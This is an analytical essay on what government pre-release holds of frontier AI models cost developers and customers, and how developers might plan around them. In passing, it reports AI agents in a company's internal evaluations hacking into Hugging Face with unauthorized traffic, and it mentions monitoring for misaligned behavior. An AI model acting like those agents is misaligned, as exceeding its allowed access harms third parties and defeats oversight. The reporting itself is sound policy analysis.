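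According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that tighter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and scale faster. A single 30-day hold is a small part of that risk. The risk would grow if reviews became longer or open-weight models narrowed the gap with leading models. If a hold lasted as long as that gap, customers could get an equally good model elsewhere by the time the held one was released.

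A common hold can also affect developers unequally. If the rule took effect on June 1, a developer that launched on May 31 would get 30 extra days on the market before a rival that had planned to launch in June. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when reviews differ in length. If one developer's review takes 20 days and another's takes 30, the second developer in effect faces a common hold of 20 days plus a single-firm hold of 10.

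A standing rule would apply a 30-day hold to every major release. A developer with four such releases a year, each adding 10% to revenue, would lose the equivalent of 12 days of revenue annually, or about $2.2 billion at the third quarter's pace, even if it lost nothing to rivals.

### Who else pays, and what the wait buys

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out a mathematical model of the point that customers with a good alternative hardly wait at all. Withholding a model delays only the people who have no other route to a similar capability. In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, and the chance that it has found one by time *t* is

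1 − *e*^(−*λt*)

where *λ* is the rate at which that group finds substitutes. The routes could include a rival's product, a foreign release or theft.

When the government holds only one developer's model, most of that developer's customers can immediately buy something similar from a rival, so *λ* is very high for them. The developer loses their business, though the customers themselves lose little. When the government holds every leading developer's new model, *λ* falls and the developers keep more of their customers, partly because those customers have nowhere better to go. The customers then lose more by waiting, and the formula for the developer's loss doesn't include their losses.

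It also leaves out any harm the hold prevents. Commey treats a developer's objective as its profit minus the share of its model's harm that it has to bear. If that share is small, the developer counts nearly all of the lost sales and little of the harm avoided. A hold that costs Anthropic $1.5 billion could therefore be worthwhile or wasteful for everyone else, and Commey concludes that a developer's own preferences are a poor guide to whether it is worthwhile.

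One possible benefit is a head start for defenders, who could use the model to find and fix security flaws before attackers have it. It works only if they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. With defenders finishing at rate *μ*, attackers finding substitutes at rate *λ* and a window of length *τ*, the chance of that is

*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

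Commey's example uses rates of 2.5 a year for defenders and 0.95 a year for attackers, so defenders need about five months on average and attackers about a year. A defender then has an 18% chance of finishing within a 30-day window and before the attacker. The 90 days in the May draft of the executive order would have raised that chance to 42%. The rates are illustrative rather than measured, but if deployment does take months, 30 days is too short for most defenders, whatever it costs the developer.

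### The June suspension as a test

Anthropic's 19 days without Fable 5 are the closest thing to a test of the formula. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day. If Fable 5 would have added 6% to revenue, the suspension cost 1.14 days of revenue, not counting any business lost to rivals. That is about $145 million, or a little over 1% of the quarter's revenue.

The true figure is lower because most of Anthropic's paid plans included Fable at no extra charge until June 22, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic would have earned little extra from those subscribers during the first ten days of the suspension anyway.

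Revenue loosely fits the estimate. Hammond reports that growth slowed in June, largely because of the suspension, and then rebounded, but doesn't say how much it slowed. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Ramp found that Anthropic's share of businesses rose by another 1.1 points in July, so if customers left because of the suspension, others more than replaced them.

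FutureSearch reran its forecasts on June 18, while both models were still offline, to estimate the suspension's effect on the company's prospects. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares the results with those from before the suspension. The bracketed ranges are meant to have an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

| Forecast | Before the suspension | During the suspension |
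|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, May 2027 | $93 billion ($58 billion to $145 billion) | $93 billion ($58 billion to $149 billion) |
| Market value 90 days after listing | $1.05 trillion ($750 billion to $1.60 trillion) | $1.09 trillion ($627 billion to $1.84 trillion) |
| Date of the share sale | December 20, 2026 (September 2026 to May 2027) | December 15, 2026 (September 2026 to April 2028) |
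| Chance of a share sale before May 21, 2027 | About 88% | About 78% |

The middle forecasts barely changed. FutureSearch reasoned that the order did not affect most of the business, including the coding product Claude Code, which ran on Anthropic's older models. It attributed the small rise in market value to SpaceX's strong stock market debut, which had raised expectations for other large technology companies.

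However, the low end of the range for market value fell by $123 billion, because investors might discount a company whose best product the government could switch off. The late end of the range for the share sale moved almost a year later. After the government lifted the order, FutureSearch raised the low end for market value to about $720 billion, reversing three-quarters of the fall.

A fall of $123 billion at the low end can't be compared directly with $145 million of lost sales, because the fall is an unlikely outcome and the lost sales are an expected loss. But the gap is too wide for lost sales to explain. FutureSearch saw a danger that the order, which had no end date, might last into 2027 or come back later, and the formula doesn't account for that. A 30-day hold with a firm end date would create much less of this danger, even though it would last 11 days longer than the suspension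 did.

FutureSearch's numbers are one forecaster's judgment, and some of its other forecasts for Anthropic have been far off. On October 26, its middle forecast for Anthropic's value at the end of its first trading day was $1.81 trillion (FutureSearch, 2026), and the actual value was 29% lower. That error is several times the fall that FutureSearch attributed to the suspension, so its before-and-after comparison is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

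Anthropic was still a private company in June, so there is no share price to check the forecasts against. Commentators saw a risk to its planned share sale. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who expected Anthropic and the administration to reconcile within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. He also thought foreign customers might gradually switch to suppliers in their own countries, though he said Europe has no real alternative of its own.

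Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic priced them at $83 in November, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and its first-day value was about a third higher than the $965 billion that private investors had agreed on in May. Revenue had grown a great deal in between, so the rise shows only that any lasting damage from the suspension was smaller than the gains from everything else.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that restrictions similar to the suspension could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners and employees, whatever the final outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The company also warned of "material revenue losses," but in connection with its dispute with the Defense Department, during which the president ordered federal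 agencies to stop using its models. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports a further warning about that dispute, that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

These warnings are weak evidence of how large the cost would be. A company selling shares has good reason to mention every serious risk, since investors can sue over one it left out, and the risk section of this prospectus runs to about 94 pages. The warning about contracts is more specific than the rest. It suggests a cost that sales figures would not show, because a customer might stay with Anthropic but insist on the right to leave if a model becomes unavailable.

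The June episode isn't enough to show how much a typical hold would cost. Anthropic had been selling Fable for only three days, so few customers had built anything that depended on it. A company that had spent months adapting its software to a model would be hurt more by losing it, and might be slower to trust the supplier again. A hold before launch would do less harm of this kind, since customers wouldn't yet depend on the model.

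Competition was also weaker than usual during those weeks because GPT-5.6, the new model from Anthropic's closest rival, OpenAI, was under a partial hold of its own. If GPT-5.6 had gone on general sale in mid-June, more of Anthropic's customers might have tried it and stayed with it.

Revenue was growing too fast for anyone to see an effect of the expected size. It rose by almost 18% a month between May and July, and at that pace a 6% change from one model equals about 11 days of growth. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 also went on sale within weeks of Fable's return and changed what businesses were buying.

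## How would AI developers plan for a hold they could foresee?

The June holds left developers little time to prepare. Since then, they have had a rough expectation of up to 30 days of government access before a major release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider adding those days to their release schedules, much as merger lawyers set an outside date by estimating how long the slowest approval will take.

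Merging companies also shorten the wait by starting part of it early, and AI developers can copy some of their methods. In the table, "observed" means a developer has publicly used the method, and "inferred" means only that a developer would have reason to use it.

| Method | Nearest merger practice | Evidence from AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Submit an early version | Starting the waiting period before signing, as Paramount did | Observed: OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for a month before its preview |
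| Count back from the end of review to set the launch date | Setting the outside date | Inferred from lawyers' advice |
| Release first to approved partners | None | Observed: GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Ship updates too small to need review | Keeping a deal below the size that requires a filing | Inferred |
| Use the model internally | None, since merging companies can't combine early | Observed before release, but only inferred during a government review |

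### Running the review alongside other work

Suppose a model needs 20 more days of safety work, and the developer then wants trusted partners to use it for 10 days before the public launch. The government takes its full 30 days.

| Schedule | Days until public launch | Delay from the review |
|---|---|---|
| No government review | 30 | None |
| Safety work, then review, then partners | 60 | 30 days |
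| Review during the safety work, then partners | 40 | 10 days |
| Review during both | 30 | None |

Submitting the model early saves 20 days. The June order leaves room for early submission because developers can ask whether a model still "under development" is covered. But in August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

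The officials' preference makes sense, because 20 days of work can change a model. Further training might add an ability that nobody has tested, or a new filter might fix a flaw that testers spent a week documenting. In the example, testers would have the final version for the last ten days of the review, long enough to repeat the most important tests. If the safety work took all 30 days, the review would end before they could test the final version.

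The tested version sometimes differs from the released one on purpose. Under the testing agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May, developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers can learn from these models what an attacker could do if every safeguard failed, but not how likely the safeguards are to fail. Anthropic has promised early access to both its models and their safeguards so that the government can test each.

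An early review doesn't guarantee that the government won't intervene later. Before launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had US government testers, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside organizations spend thousands of hours trying to break them. Quartz (2026) reports that none found a universal jailbreak, but the Commerce Department's directive arrived three days after launch. Paramount similarly faced a lawsuit from states after its federal waiting period had ended.

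The fastest schedule in the table gives partners access while the government tests the model. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-5.6, but the June order puts the government's 30 days before the partner phase, so the 40-day schedule is the best a developer can do if the government takes all 30 days. The partner phase can be short. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

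Partners can improve a review because they use the model on real systems and may notice problems that a government laboratory would miss. That helps only if the developer leaves time to fix what they find. Early access can also put the partners' competitors at a disadvantage. Fenwick points out that businesses mostly wait together during a delay, unless one gets access that its rivals can't.

### Choosing a launch date

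Developers who plan backward from the end of the review avoid breaking promises to customers and paying for computers before there is anything to run on them, but the model doesn't become available any sooner.

An announced release date could weaken the review by making even a short delay hard to accept, as an approaching outside date does for a buyer. If on day 28 the testers ask for another week, the developer has to refuse them or disappoint its customers. It can avoid this by keeping the date private, or by building some slack into it before the announcement.

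Planning is harder because even the companies in the process don't have a copy of the rules. At the August meeting, the White House didn't let them scan or photograph the framework, and they have been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Axios' sources also said it was still unclear how developers should approach the government and who would review the models.

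GPT-6 Astra went through a voluntary review under these conditions. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the review a "productive process." That fits the idea that a review costs less when a company expects it, but Altman also had good reason to be polite. OpenAI had separately slowed the release to add safety tests, so the review may have added little delay.

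### Keeping updates below the threshold

A developer could avoid review by splitting one large release into several small ones. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. One of Axios's sources summarized the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean." Outsiders would therefore find it hard to detect a release split to avoid review.

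Suppose the government reviewed any model that scored at least 5 points higher on Epoch AI's index than the developer's previous release. A developer could then ship three updates of 4 points each without a review. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, this would take about ten months and put the developer's newest model 12 points ahead of the last one the government reviewed. The government could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one it reviewed, so the second update would trigger a review.

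Exempting small updates is still useful. Fenwick notes that if a developer includes a fix for a known flaw in its next big release, a 30-day hold leaves customers with the flaw for another month. An exemption lets the developer ship the fix separately, so customers can get it while the big release is under review.

The framework also excludes open models, so a developer could avoid review by releasing an open-weight model. But the developer would give up much of the revenue from selling access, and it couldn't take the model back if testers later found something dangerous.

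### Using the model while it waits

OpenAI used Astra internally before releasing it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, then restricted use for a period before giving more staff the model as a coding agent. It paused any internal work that didn't meet its new safeguards. It used what it learned to shape the protections for the public launch, including a system that monitors for misaligned behavior.

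Internal use lowers the cost of a hold because the developer can benefit from the model before selling it, especially if it helps build the next one. The government's framework may limit that use. Axios reports that employees would have limited access to a model during the 30-day review, with secure storage and detailed logs, but doesn't specify whether they are the developer's employees or the government's. If they are the developer's, a hold could delay research as well as sales, and the earlier cost formula would understate the loss because it counts only lost revenue.

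But some of the danger arises inside the company. The AI agents that hacked into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). A review that starts when a model is nearly ready to launch comes too late to catch danger of this kind.

### SoftBank's deadline for OpenAI

AI developers already have some experience with contracts in which a regulator's timing affects how much money they receive. On March 31, 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) lists two payments, $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured its for-profit arm by the end of 2025, or by early 2026 in certain circumstances.

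Missing the deadline would therefore have cut the total investment from $40 billion to $20 billion. SoftBank planned to pass $10 billion of the full investment on to other investors, so Fortune (2025) described SoftBank's own contribution as falling from $30 billion to $20 billion. Fortune's source said OpenAI could look for other investors to make up the difference.

If SoftBank had withheld the $20 billion, OpenAI would not have lost $20 billion, because it would have kept the shares it was going to exchange for the money. The cost would have been the worse terms it might have had to accept elsewhere, plus any damage it suffered while short of cash. For example, if it had raised the $20 billion at a share price 10% lower, it would have given up shares worth about $22.2 billion at SoftBank's price, and its existing owners would have lost about $2.2 billion.

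The attorneys general of Delaware and California could each have opposed the restructuring, so OpenAI couldn't safely meet the condition until both had decided not to. Delaware's review took more than a year and ended on October 28, 2025 with a "statement of no objection," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That was 64 days before the end of the year. California did not oppose the plan either, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.

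OpenAI made concessions to complete its restructuring. It had originally proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but it later promised to keep the nonprofit in control. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a new product, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The deadline gave OpenAI a reason to compromise, as an approaching outside date would in a merger, but it's impossible to tell how much the deadline mattered because OpenAI also wanted the restructuring for other reasons.

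According to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank paid in full, investing $7.5 billion in April and $22.5 billion on December 26. Other investors contributed $11 billion, for a total of $41 billion.

The condition worked more like an outside date than a ticking fee, because the reduction would have been the same whether OpenAI missed the final deadline by a day or six months. An investor could attach a similar condition to a model launch, and a short hold could then put far more money at risk than the value of the sales it delayed.

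### Do other contracts cover a government hold?

Public sources include advice about such clauses but no clear example of a signed one. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) recommends that business contracts state who bears the burden of a delay caused by a review, since neither the developer nor its customer fully controls the timing. Fenwick tells businesses not to promise their customers anything that depends on a new model being available on its first day, and suggests building products that can switch to a different model.

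Investment announcements contain little more detail. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) says the company agreed in February 2026 to put another $30 billion into OpenAI, subject to "customary closing conditions." An outsider can't tell from that phrase whether a government hold would matter. Cloud contracts could matter too, because a developer may have to pay for computing capacity whether or not it has a new model to run.

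Customers might ask AI developers for terms like those in merger agreements. Suppose a business pays $1 million a month for a service due to include a new model from July 1. The developer could give the business a $5,000 credit for each day the model is late, like a ticking fee, and let it cancel after 60 days, like an outside date. A 30-day hold would then cost the developer $150,000 in credits, and after a 61-day hold it could lose the customer.

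The developer would also have more reason to hurry the review. It might answer testers' questions faster, which would help everyone, or it might resist a safety fix that takes two weeks. Merger agreements address a similar problem with an efforts clause. An AI contract could give the developer extra time, without penalty, for safety work that testers request.

### A fixed 30 days or an open-ended review

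As TechTarget notes, the June order doesn't specify what happens if the review finds a national security problem. A 30-day review could therefore turn into an open-ended hold.

The June holds had no end dates. David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety problem so that Fable could return "as soon as possible," according to InfoQ (2026). Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that when the limits on GPT-5.6 ended in July, a White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI a "green light," saying the company didn't need permission. Developers can't easily plan a release date around an approval that the government says they don't need.

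Uncertainty about how long a review will take can add costs even when the average length is the same. Suppose one review always takes 30 days, while another takes 15 days four times in five and 90 days otherwise, so both average 30 days. The developer needs to reserve extra computers for the launch at $2 million a day, with 14 days' notice. With the fixed review, it can reserve them from day 30 and waste nothing. With the variable one, reserving them from day 15 would carry a one-in-five chance of paying for 75 idle days, an expected waste of $30 million. Waiting for the review to end before reserving them would delay every launch by 14 days.

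A fixed limit is worse for the testers when a model needs the full 90 days. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose measuring this problem with two published numbers for each new generation of models. *Time to build* is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access needs to finish a review with contents set in advance.

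The term *review debt* refers to the backlog that builds up when a developer trains or releases its next model before anyone has resolved important questions about the last one. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 60 days and a proper check takes 90 days. One team would complete four checks while the developer built six models. A second team would clear the backlog, but each check would still end 30 days after the next model was ready. If the government had to stop each check after 30 days, it would finish only a third of it.

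Rosenbacke and colleagues don't think checking has to be faster than building, and they warn that a long review can still be a bad one. They also have no measurements of both times for a real model. Their best example is the OpenAI incident, in which engineers with full access saw some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit about two months later, in July. One incident can't show how long a typical review should take, but it's a reason to doubt that 30 days will always be enough.

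Their alternative is for each developer to publish, in advance, what must be finished before it takes the next step. The length of the review could then vary, but everyone would know what would end it. A developer could still cheat by writing an easy list or declaring the work complete too soon, so they want an outside supervisor to keep the records. (Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in the idea.)

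Merger timing agreements offer a compromise between a fixed and an open-ended review. Under Rent-A-Center's agreement, the 45-day clock started only when the companies had given the FTC what it asked for, so the length of the wait depended partly on the companies. An AI review could last 30 days from the day the developer submits a nearly final model with its safeguards, and pause if the developer retrains the model substantially. Submitting an unfinished version would save little time. The government would still need a way to extend the review if testers found something dangerous on day 29, but it could be required to give a reason and a new end date.
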